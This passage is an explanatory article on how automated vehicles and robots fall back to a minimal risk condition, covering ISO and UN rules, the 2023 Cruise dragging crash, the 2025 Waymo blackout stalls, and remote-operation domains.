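The standard sorts the maneuvers by where the car ends up. In a *straight stop* (type 1), the car brakes in a straight line. In an *in-lane stop* (type 2), it also steers to stay in its lane, which matters on a curve. A *road shoulder stop* takes the car out of traffic and usually involves the least risk on a highway, but it requires a free shoulder and enough working sensors to change lanes. ISO 23793-1 contains requirements and test procedures only for straight and in-lane stops. A second part, on shoulder stops, is still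 a draft.

The best type of maneuver depends on the vehicle and on what has gone wrong. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in a European glossary, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once. ISO's framework also allows the type to change during the maneuver. For instance, if a car on its way to the shoulder loses the radar that covers the next lane, it could give up the lane change and stop where it is.

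### Nearly 30 reasons to stop

ISO 23793-1 covers the minimal risk maneuver (MRM) from start to finish but not the decision to begin it. ISO explains that many situations can trigger an MRM and that the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. Kröger and Brettin offer a classification with 27 entries in three groups.

The largest group, with 17 entries, covers problems within the operational design domain. Some are faults, such as a software error, a dead power supply or damage from an accident. Others are radio link interruptions. The rest come from the surroundings, including flash ice, local fog, objects on the road, worn lane markings and other drivers who break the rules. Four entries concern the limits of the domain, such as the vehicle leaving it when the driver has not taken over. The last six cover what the designers did not expect. They include hazards the designers could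 have foreseen but did not consider, known hazards that are stronger than the designers assumed, and misbehaving passengers.

The list mixes faults, which ISO 26262 covers, with triggering conditions and insufficiencies of specification, which ISO 21448 covers. One maneuver has to handle all of them, although they leave the car in very different condition. A car that stops for a fallen tree still has all its sensors and can look for a good place to stop, while one with a failing power supply may have only seconds of steering left.

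Kröger and Brettin don't claim that the list is complete, and its categories overlap. For example, poor road markings are listed among the problems within the domain, and incorrect markings among the problems at its limits. The last group is also hard to use in practice, because a car can only start a maneuver for an unexpected reason if it detects that something is wrong. In some of their scenarios, the car would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its design conditions. They therefore ask whether someone outside the car should monitor it continuously.

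### The 2026 UN rules

The newest international rules on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and its counterpart, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead of "minimal risk condition". WP.29, the United Nations forum that harmonizes vehicle regulations, adopted Regulation No. 185 at its session of June 22–26, 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks such documents. A proposed amendment, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, replaced a leftover "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

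"Mitigated risk" describes such stops more accurately than "minimal risk" because it means only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been. Nobody has to show that the car had no better option. But the old term at least gave people a reason to ask whether a better option existed.

Neither text binds manufacturers everywhere yet. Regulation No. 185 was still a draft in a notification of July 30, 2026 (United Nations, 2026). It falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognize each other's vehicle approvals, and it will count as adopted six months after the notification unless more than one fifth of them object. The global technical regulation falls under a separate 1998 agreement, which includes the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process to bring such a regulation into national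 law, in whole or in part, and must give written reasons if it decides it cannot.

According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict pass/fail tests. The January draft's central requirement is that a system be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" (quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026).

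According to the proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the fallback requirements likewise specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the guidance, the vehicle is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and perhaps the hazard lights. Example end states are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, and leaving the highway for the nearest parking spot. Each successive option takes the vehicle further from fast traffic but requires it to drive further while impaired. The general duty could limit a manufacturer's choice, because a careful driver with a failing engine would be unlikely to stay in the fast lane if the shoulder were free, but an authority would have to draw that conclusion itself.

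In April 2026, SAE proposed a stricter reading, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). After a vehicle leaves its operational design domain, features with and without a fallback user would both have to aim for a stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. ISO 23793-1, by contrast, tolerates a stop in the lane even where the law forbids it. Four days later, another proposal recommended leaving out an explanation of how the two kinds of feature differ in their fallbacks. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Proposal to remove explanation* (2026), the working group had not fully explored the differences and preferred to leave them to its next phase. The guidance is on WP.29's agenda for November 2026, so its wording may still change.

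SAE also pointed out a gap in the reporting rules. Manufacturers have to report when a system fails to reach a necessary mitigated risk condition, but they don't have to report when the vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place or when conflicts occur during it, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026). The regulation also doesn't define an unsafe place to stop. The last changes before the June vote amended the fallback requirements and data recording specifications, but the summary of these changes mentions no new reporting duty for unsafe stops.

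If the gap remains, authorities will learn how often cars fail to stop but much less about how often they stop badly. Other reporting rules will cover some of these cases, particularly if somebody gets hurt, but reports of near misses would be valuable too. Robotaxi fallbacks already went wrong in San Francisco in 2023 and 2025. A regulator that wanted to define bad stops could draw on SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025), which sorts the ways driverless vehicles stop and proposes common terms for them.

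### When the least risky option is still unsafe

According to Stolte and colleagues, a safe state has to keep the risk below what society accepts, but an MRC does not. Kröger and Brettin describe an MRC as the state with the least risk in the current situation, and sometimes every available option is bad. For example, a car that loses its steering in the middle lane at night can do little better than brake and switch on its lights, which leaves it in an MRC but still in serious danger.

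A stop can also become less safe over time. A shoulder that was quiet at noon may be next to heavy traffic by five o'clock, so Kröger and Brettin want vehicles to leave even a shoulder stop as soon as possible.

The stopping place alone therefore doesn't determine whether an MRC is acceptable. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) treats the MRC as part of the strategies a vehicle needs to remain within its operational design domain, because the safety case holds only there. The paper argues for a hierarchy of MRCs to suit different degradations. As Kröger and Brettin summarize the proposal, an MRC can count as acceptable if the assessment considers how often vehicles perform the maneuver, how risky the position is, and how quickly somebody resolves it.

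A simple formula can illustrate how the three interact:

risk per hour = f × (m + s × t)

Here f is the number of stops per hour of driving, m is the risk of the maneuver itself, s is the risk per minute at a standstill, and t is the number of minutes until the car drives on or a truck removes it. The following numbers are invented, and "risk" means the probability of a crash with injuries:

| Invented case | Stops per 1,000 hours (f) | Risk of the maneuver, per million (m) | Risk per minute standing, per million (s) | Minutes until resolved (t) | Injury crashes per 10 million hours |
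|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In lane, slow help | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 6.1 |
| In lane, quick help | 1 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 1.1 |
| On the shoulder, slow help | 1 | 50 | 1 | 30 | 0.8 |
| On the shoulder, slow help, frequent stops | 10 | 50 | 1 | 30 | 8.0 |

In the first row, each stop carries a risk of 10 + 20 × 30 = 610 in a million, nearly all of it from the half hour in the lane. Stopping on the shoulder is riskier to perform because the car has to change lanes, but it is much safer over half an hour. The car that stops on the shoulder ten times as often is still the worst of the four, although ranking the cars only by where they stop would put it above both cars that stop in the lane.

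The best maneuver also depends on how long the car will be stopped. With these numbers, stopping in the lane is less risky if a remote operator can get the car moving within 2.1 minutes, and stopping on the shoulder is less risky if help takes longer. The car has to select a maneuver before the length of the wait is known, so the manufacturer has to plan the maneuver and the support service together.

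The result is a rate of harm per hour, the same form as an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448, so developers could compare the two. But the formula assumes that each minute at a standstill is equally dangerous, although a car is probably hardest to avoid just after it stops, and traffic may build up later. It also omits the risk of driving off again, which would need its own term inside the brackets. A car that never stops would have a calculated risk of zero, even if it drove blindly through fog, so developers have to account for the risk of not stopping elsewhere in the safety argument. If f comes from driving on dry roads, it will be too low for a winter in which every fog bank stops the car.

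### How a car leaves a minimal risk condition

Kröger and Brettin find that most rules and research end when the car stops. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover the drive up to that point. Under the EU regulation, a fully automated vehicle may leave the MRC only after confirmation that the cause is no longer present. This confirmation can come from the driving system's self-checks "or/and" from an operator on board or at a remote site. ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before operation resumes. On this wording, a car that stopped for fog and drove away after its own checks found that the fog had lifted, without human interaction, could comply with the EU regulation but not with ISO 23793-1.

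National rules add some details. In Germany and Switzerland, a remote operator reviews the maneuvers the driving system proposes for returning to traffic, and accepts one or selects another. In Switzerland, if the system cannot move the car by itself, only a driver on site may move it. But the rules do not cover how to remove a car whose defect persists, or what to do after a partial failure, such as losing a backup power supply in a car that can otherwise still drive. The EU leaves the instructions for taking over to the manufacturer's operating manual.

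A remote operator faces a hard decision when a fault stops a car in a highway lane. Moving the car to the shoulder would usually lower the risk, but on the way the connection could drop and leave it in a worse position, the fault could make it swerve into the next lane, or it could surprise drivers who expected it to stay put. A car on the shoulder is less urgent to move, and even if it is fit to drive again, it still has to merge into fast traffic. Kröger and Brettin think an operator may reasonably leave it there even after the original problem has gone. On city streets, speeds are lower and drivers are more used to stationary cars, so both waiting and moving are less dangerous.

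To study such decisions, they built "scenario trees" for five of the reasons on their list, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. Each tree starts from a cause, such as a failed power supply, and branches at yes-or-no questions until it reaches an end state. In most cases the car could start the maneuver safely and reach an MRC. Many branches then ended with a temporary return to the road, sometimes with a partly defective driving system, for which the operator would bear responsibility. The trees show which decisions can arise but not how often, because they have no probabilities. Such a small group may also have missed branches. Still, the trees make it plausible that a rule like "check that the cause is gone, then drive on" covers only the easy cases.

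Kröger and Brettin also find it paradoxical that a system built to remove human error depends on a human at its most difficult moment. This person may have had nothing to do for hours and then has to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly, mainly through the sensors of the car that got into trouble. With better technology, the car could do part of this job by checking its own condition and drafting a plan for leaving its position. Duplicate power supplies and differently designed backup systems would make stops rarer. Kröger and Brettin still consider outside help indispensable while such cars are being introduced.

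In the worst case, the operator must either leave the car in an unacceptable position or move it at an unacceptable risk. No rule for operators can remove that dilemma, and the paper suggests keeping cars off roads where a fallback could end this way. Its analysis covers only privately owned cars, one at a time. In a fleet, one cause can stop many vehicles at once, and even a good shoulder may not have enough room for them.

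## Robotaxi fallbacks that went wrong: San Francisco, 2023 and 2025

A fallback can fail by moving the vehicle when it should stay put or by leaving it in place when it should move, and both have happened in San Francisco. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the street while trying to pull over. In December 2025, a power outage left Waymo robotaxis standing in intersections and traffic lanes, where some blocked fire crews and an ambulance.

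### The Cruise collision, second by second

The most detailed account comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. Its analysis is an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. Much of the analysis is redacted, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) points out that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the report's separate timelines into one.

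At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. The light turned green, and a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times below count from the robotaxi's first contact with her:

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
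| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic makes her stop in the Nissan's lane | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
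| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel rotation triggers a stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good | 0 |

The software had tracked the woman for 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. It predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it only checked whether either path would cross the robotaxi's own. After the impact, it tracked her only intermittently. The robotaxi finally braked because something unidentified was in the road ahead.

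Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had been commanded to brake when she landed, 0.78 seconds before contact. Yet Exponent writes in its summary that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which came two seconds earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile, and Koopman concludes that the robotaxi had time to stop. Exponent is more convincing about human drivers, who typically need more than a second just to react.

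To work out which side of the car had been hit, the collision detection software used the object tracks from just before contact. At that moment the woman was so close to the bumper that the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. This triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

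The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was. But its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the car drove off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 meters) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

The car stopped early only because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which its self-monitoring treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, Koopman notes, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

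### The collision in SOTIF terms

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman takes this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies and cites ISO 21448. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, still calls the problem a defect, the term used in recalls.

In the dragging, the triggering condition was a person low on the ground, directly in front of the car, at the moment of impact. This activated a performance insufficiency, the tracking software's inability to locate a person that close to the bumper. The resulting output insufficiency was the false report of a side impact, and the hazardous behavior was driving on after hitting someone. This became a hazardous event because the woman was trapped underneath and nobody could control the car in time. Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of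 the impact, but it was already pulling over.

The map error was a second insufficiency. Exponent's account suggests that the car would have stayed put if it had located the impact correctly or if its map had been correct. Each weakness was therefore a multiple-point insufficiency, meaning that it was harmless without the other.

The specification was arguably insufficient too, and this may be the most important of the three insufficiencies. Cruise's software treated every struck object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Exponent points out that the software's failure to recognize the woman as a person therefore didn't change what the car did after the impact. But the rules let the car drive away after hitting a possible pedestrian if the impact seemed to be on the side. A rule to stay put would have made the car's misjudgment of this impact harmless, while better tracking would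 only make such misjudgments rarer. Exponent writes that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise staff defended the software by calling the scenario an "insane hypothetical", according to Koopman. A developer is unlikely to think of a hit-and-run driver throwing a pedestrian into the next lane, but a triggering condition doesn't have to include how the pedestrian got there. Cyclists fall and people stumble, so a developer could reasonably ask what the car does after it hits someone lying on the road. Described this way, the scenario could have moved from Area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to Area 2 (known and hazardous) before Cruise carried any passengers.

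### A fallback that relied on the failed perception

The pull-over was itself a fallback, which Cruise had designed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from traffic. But the software chose the maneuver using object tracks that had just become unreliable, so one weakness in perception affected both normal driving and the fallback. The car finally stopped because of a signal from its wheel sensors, which work without recognizing objects.

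The car did end up in the "stable, stopped condition" described in the current SAE J3016 definition, but with a tire on the woman's leg. Koopman argues that a vehicle should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath. He also recommends a short wait for remote assistance, which would have prevented the dragging. He suspects that Cruise chose to clear the lane quickly because the public had criticized its stranded cars for blocking traffic.

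### What the recall changed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated November 2, covers 950 copies of its driverless software. It describes the defect as the car pulling over when it should remain stationary, such as after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise updated the collision detection software to fix this, and states that a car with the update would have remained stationary on October 2. By the time of the report, California had suspended Cruise's driverless permit and Cruise had paused its driverless fleet, so only the supervised test cars received the update at first.

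Neither this report nor the official form that followed five days later, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), explains how the new software determines when to keep the car stopped. If it still relies on the same object tracks, it could misclassify a different collision and make the car pull over again. It would be easier to verify a rule that keeps the car stopped after it hits any possible pedestrian until a person has checked the scene. But that rule would also leave more cars standing in traffic while they wait for an answer, which went badly in the second incident.

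### The power outage of December 20, 2025

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, roughly a third of the utility's customers there, according to KTVU's *PG&E*. Traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and then take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But a car sometimes asked remote staff to confirm its choice first, a precaution from the early days of the service. The outage caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

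*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives a more detailed and less flattering account, citing Waymo's figures. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars operating in the outage area stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. In 96 percent of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. In up to 64 cases, somebody may have had to retrieve it.

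A few of the stops had serious consequences:

- Firefighters on their way to the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews.
- A stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Another car fully blocked a street that a fire crew needed to reach a fire near Grant Avenue.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the car blocking the fire crew, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

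Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. and instructed its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in groups. Suspending service did not immediately clear the streets, and the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

The cars that waited for an answer may not have been performing a minimal risk maneuver. They were going to continue once somebody confirmed their choice, which looks more like what ISO 23793-1 calls a temporary stop, although either kind of stop can block an ambulance behind the car. The later order to pull over fits the idea of a fallback better.

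### Changes and later findings

Waymo's main change was to give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and expand its training for first responders. Fewer requests for remote checks should shorten the backlog, but they also reduce human oversight of the crossings. The 7,000 crossings are only modest evidence that this is safe. Even if none of them led to a crash, the 3/r rule would only put the crash rate below about one in 2,300, and remote checks helped with some of the 7,000.

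City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing in March 2026 and were still not convinced that its promises were enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, close to the city's estimate. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were operating in the area.

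On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck again in heavy traffic after a fireworks show. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Better information about power outages would not have helped. The city now uses geofences, or virtual boundaries, to keep robotaxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

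### Why many stops are a different hazard

If one robotaxi waits at an intersection for two minutes while a remote operator helps it, other drivers can usually go around it. But each car's wait depends on how many others are in the queue, so delays can grow quickly when hundreds of cars need help.

Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and 20 remote operators, and each operator answers one question per minute. On a normal day, a car drives for 100 minutes between questions. The fleet then asks about 8 questions per minute, and the operators easily keep up. During an outage, a car has a question after every 20 minutes of driving. If all the cars kept moving, they would ask 40 questions per minute, twice as many as the operators can answer. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest ask only 20 questions per minute:

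waiting cars = N − c × D = 800 − 20 × 20 = 400

N is the number of cars, c is the answers given per minute, and D is the minutes a car drives between questions. Half the fleet is now stopped, and each car waits 20 minutes on average for an answer that takes one minute to give. No car has a fault, and each is doing what its developers intended.

With 400 cars instead of 800, the same operators could just about keep up, and there would be almost no queue. A developer who tested the procedure with the smaller fleet would have seen little sign of trouble, which may be why Waymo found that its confirmation requests worked well in smaller outages. If Waymo's remedy of better information doubled the driving time between questions to 40 minutes, the queue would nearly disappear even with 800 cars.

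Each minute at a standstill also becomes more dangerous when other cars have blocked the way around. GSMinfo reports that six Waymo cars blocked one intersection and seven blocked a street elsewhere. Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the company's remote assistance handles each car separately.

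The outage also increased the need for clear streets. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58 percent more than on an average day, partly because people were stuck in elevators. A safety analysis that treated stopped cars and ambulance trips as independent events would have missed this connection. The hazard analysis for a fleet therefore needs scenarios in which one cause stops many vehicles and creates an emergency at the same time.

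### What two incidents can't show about frequency

The collision was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than 5 million miles of driving, according to the Quinn Emanuel report. If such injuries occur independently and at a constant rate, one in 5 million miles is consistent with a rate between about one per 0.9 million miles and one per 200 million miles, at 95 percent confidence. Even this wide range understates the uncertainty, because the crash was selected for study after it happened. Cruise used past driving data and simulations to estimate that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. That estimate is more informative than the single crash, but it comes from the company whose software the regulator considered at fault. No comparable figure exists for how many pull-overs after a collision went well.

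Counting miles doesn't help much for the outage, because all 829 cars experienced the same blackout and so provide only one observation of how a fleet performs in a blackout. The share of stops that may have required retrieval, 4 percent that evening, could be higher or lower in an earthquake. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday, but it warns that its staff were too busy to record everything and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. The city can't fill this gap because Waymo has kept the locations and durations of the individual stops confidential.

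The two cases can still show that a type of failure is possible and how it happens. This is enough to add that failure to a hazard analysis, but not to set an acceptance criterion.

### Two requirements for a robot's fallback

**A robot should check for contact with a person before it moves.** Many robot arms return to a rest position after an interruption. If the breakfast robot's arm has pinned a child's hand against the table, this movement could make the injury worse. The check should not depend on the VLA or the camera that missed the hand. Touch sensors on the arm could detect that something is still pressing against it. Torque sensors in the joints could detect resistance, but if they do so only after the arm starts to pull, they would be as late as the wheel sensors were in the Cruise car.

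Developers also have to specify what happens if the check gives no clear answer. For a car, the best default is usually to stay stopped until someone has looked. A robot may have to do more, because a gripper that stays closed around a finger keeps hurting it. Opening the gripper may then be safer than holding still or retracting the arm, unless the gripper is also holding something dangerous to drop, such as a kettle.

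A power cut, network failure or bad software update could stop every robot in a building at once. Twenty delivery robots in a hospital might each choose a reasonable place to stop and together block the corridor to the operating rooms. Developers should therefore work out how many robots a single cause can stop, where they would stand, and how long the last one would wait for help. SFMTA similarly asks robotaxi companies for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them. People at the scene also need a way to move a robot without calling a hotline.

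The requirements can conflict, because the safest response to possible contact is often to wait for a person, and waiting robotaxis clogged San Francisco's streets. Developers can reduce the conflict by reserving human confirmation for rare decisions with severe consequences, such as moving after a collision, and designing robots so that they don't need to ask routine questions. An earthquake would still produce many possible contacts at once, just when remote staff are hardest to reach. Robots therefore need a release that a bystander can operate, so that a trapped person doesn't have to wait for remote staff.

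## A proposal to operate only where a fallback remains possible

Remote staff can help a stranded car only while its radio link works, and no company can guarantee that link. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) proposes allowing a person to operate a vehicle remotely only where the vehicle could still perform a minimal risk maneuver without that person. The paper is a conceptual preprint and reports no tests. One of its four authors works for Vay, which operates remotely driven cars. Vay could benefit from the simpler safety argument the paper promises, but the rule would also require it to build difficult technology.

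### A lost connection in a construction zone

An automated car reaches a construction site that lies outside its operational design domain. It calls a remote operator to guide it past the cones, after which the driving system is meant to take over again. If the connection fails halfway through, the operator can no longer help. The driving system is still on board, but its developers didn't design it for construction sites. The car might stop sensibly, hit a worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it. Brettin and colleagues call this an "undefined state".

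SAE J3016 distinguishes two kinds of remote help. In *remote assistance*, a person gives the driving system information or advice, such as a few waypoints, and the system still steers and brakes. Waymo's requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights were remote assistance. In *remote driving*, a person controls the vehicle in real time, usually with a steering wheel and pedals, and the vehicle may have no driving system. Losing the link has a more abrupt effect in remote driving because nobody is left to steer. The proposal covers both, since a driving system that needs advice outside its domain may not stop well there either.

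J3016 offers little guidance for the construction site. It requires a fallback when the driving system fails or leaves its domain, but this car left its domain before the link failed. The document has the vehicle's failure mitigation strategy handle a lost link, for example by stopping in the lane, and does not count the result as a minimal risk condition.

A manufacturer might reply that the construction site is within the car's domain as long as a remote operator helps. Brettin and colleagues answer that a system designed for the site wouldn't need help, so the operator is either unnecessary or has no backup. This argument is slightly too simple, because a car might be unable to find its way through a construction site but still able to stop there safely. The proposal depends on distinguishing these two abilities.

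### Why the car shouldn't simply brake

The simplest fallback is to brake in a straight line as soon as the link fails. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated how this would affect a car behind. They used drone recordings of a straight city street with a 50 km/h speed limit, and took every video frame in which one vehicle was following another as a starting point, about 186,000 in total.

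In each run, the front vehicle loses its link and immediately brakes, either at 3.41 m/s², which is firm but well below what a car can do, or half as hard, at 1.71 m/s². The driver behind reacts after a fixed delay. In one version this driver then brakes at 3.41 m/s² until the car stops. In the other, the driver follows a standard traffic model that adjusts the braking to the gap and the difference in speed. Neither vehicle steers. The table gives the share of starting points that led to a collision:

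| Reaction time | Firm braking ahead, constant braking behind | Firm braking ahead, traffic model behind | Half as firm ahead, constant braking behind | Half as firm ahead, traffic model behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8.1% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 s | 27.4% | 46.7% | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| 2.0 s | 49.0% | 73.1% | 19.1% | 35.0% |
| 2.5 s | 65.1% | 86.1% | 37.4% | 82.6% |

A short calculation explains why reaction time matters so much. If both vehicles start at the same speed v and brake equally hard, they need the same braking distance, but the one behind first travels on for the reaction time τ. It therefore collides if

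gap < v × τ

At 50 km/h with a reaction time of 2 seconds, the gap has to be at least 28 meters. The column for firm, constant braking therefore mostly shows how many drivers on this street followed more closely than that reaction time allows. The strength of the braking cancels out. This fits the paper's result that, with the traffic model and a reaction time of 1 second, raising the braking limit to 6.5 m/s² for both vehicles changed the collision rate only from 8.7 to 10.3 percent.

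The least realistic assumption in the runs in the table is that the driver behind never brakes harder than 3.41 m/s², even when a crash is imminent. If this driver braked at 6.5 m/s² while the front vehicle braked at 3.41, the necessary gap would fall from 28 to about 14 meters. Automatic emergency braking would also prevent some collisions, but the researchers left it out because they don't know how many cars have it switched on. The assumed reaction times of 2 seconds or more may also be longer than most drivers need. The paper cites a study that uses 2 seconds to cover the "overwhelming majority" of drivers, so many of them presumably react faster.

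Gentler braking helps the driver behind, but the car then rolls further with nobody in control and may leave its lane or hit something ahead.

Brettin and colleagues stress that these percentages are not crash rates, because consecutive frames show almost the same situation and the simulation doesn't include how often links fail or how often another car follows closely. The results show that such collisions are plausible in ordinary traffic, which is enough to keep the hazard in an ISO 21448 analysis. They treat the lost link as the triggering condition and the instruction to brake as an insufficiency of specification. They also argue that these would be additional collisions, because human drivers rarely brake this hard without a visible reason.

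### A domain limited by the fallback

Under the 2026 proposal, remote operation has its own operational design domain, limited to conditions where the vehicle can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the remote link. A dedicated onboard system performs the minimal risk maneuver, whereas ISO 23793-1 makes it a function of the driving system.

According to Brettin and colleagues, operators have so far chosen where to drive remotely mainly by network performance, such as delay and coverage. A German regulation on remotely driven vehicles requires a minimal risk maneuver but doesn't specify in detail what the system must be able to do. A British guide goes further and requires enough onboard self-driving capability to perform the maneuver safely. It warns that a straight-line stop is "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios". The proposal is therefore new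 mainly in using the availability of a fallback to set the boundary of the operating domain.

The paper classifies the possible situations with terms from Stolte and colleagues. After a fault, a *fail-safe* system gives up its function but moves to a well-defined condition and maintains a safe state. A *fail-degraded* system continues with reduced performance and also maintains a safe state. A *fail-unsafe* system can't maintain a safe state.

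| Who is driving | What happens after a fault or a lost link | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The driving system, inside its domain | The vehicle performs a minimal risk maneuver | Fail-safe |
| A remote operator, inside the domain for remote operation | The dedicated system performs the maneuver | Fail-safe, or fail-degraded if remote operation already counts as a degradation |
| Either of them, outside the respective domain | Nobody has specified what happens | Fail-unsafe |

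A minimal risk condition need not be a safe state, so the favorable labels depend on where the vehicle ends up. The proposal requires an "adequate" condition but leaves its design to others, so a manufacturer still needs an acceptance criterion.

In the paper's use case, a car is meant to drive on a highway with a speed limit of 80 km/h. The driving system can handle the highway in dry weather. A remote operator can also handle it in rain, and the fallback works in rain too. Nothing on the car can handle snow. An authority could permit this car in summer, when it would drive itself in sunshine and a remote operator would take over in rain. If snow began to fall, the car would start a minimal risk maneuver. In winter, the authority could refuse permission because snow is much more likely. A rule based only on network quality would not account for this seasonal difference.

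A car that reaches the boundary of its domain can hand over control as planned or stop while its fallback still works, but only if the boundary is noticed in time. If nobody notices that the rain has turned to snow, for example, the car becomes fail-unsafe without warning. An operator could also leave the domain deliberately. The authors advise against this but suggest studying exceptions, such as rescuing people in a natural disaster.

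According to the paper, the rule should make the connection less critical, so that developers could treat it under ordinary quality management instead of assigning it an automotive safety integrity level. That is justified only if there is also a limit on how often the connection may fail. Every stop carries some risk, even when the fallback works, so a car that loses its connection ten times as often takes that risk ten times as often.

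### Remote help for a home robot

The same problem arises indoors with NEO, a humanoid home robot made by 1X. On the product page *NEO*, 1X states that the robot works autonomously by default. For "any chore it doesn't know", the owner can schedule a company employee, called a 1X Expert, to guide it. NEO communicates over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. According to 1X's order page, owners can also pilot the robot themselves from anywhere with a phone app and a virtual reality headset. The company plans to deliver the first robots to private customers in the United States by the end of 2026, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*.

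The order page describes the expert's job as remote supervision, but SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article on the robot, reports that the expert controls NEO's movements through a headset, which is closer to remote driving than to remote assistance. In an early press test, a person controlled everything the robot did, and it still nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. As with the car at the construction site, the person steps in for tasks the onboard model hasn't learned, so that model is a doubtful backup for them.

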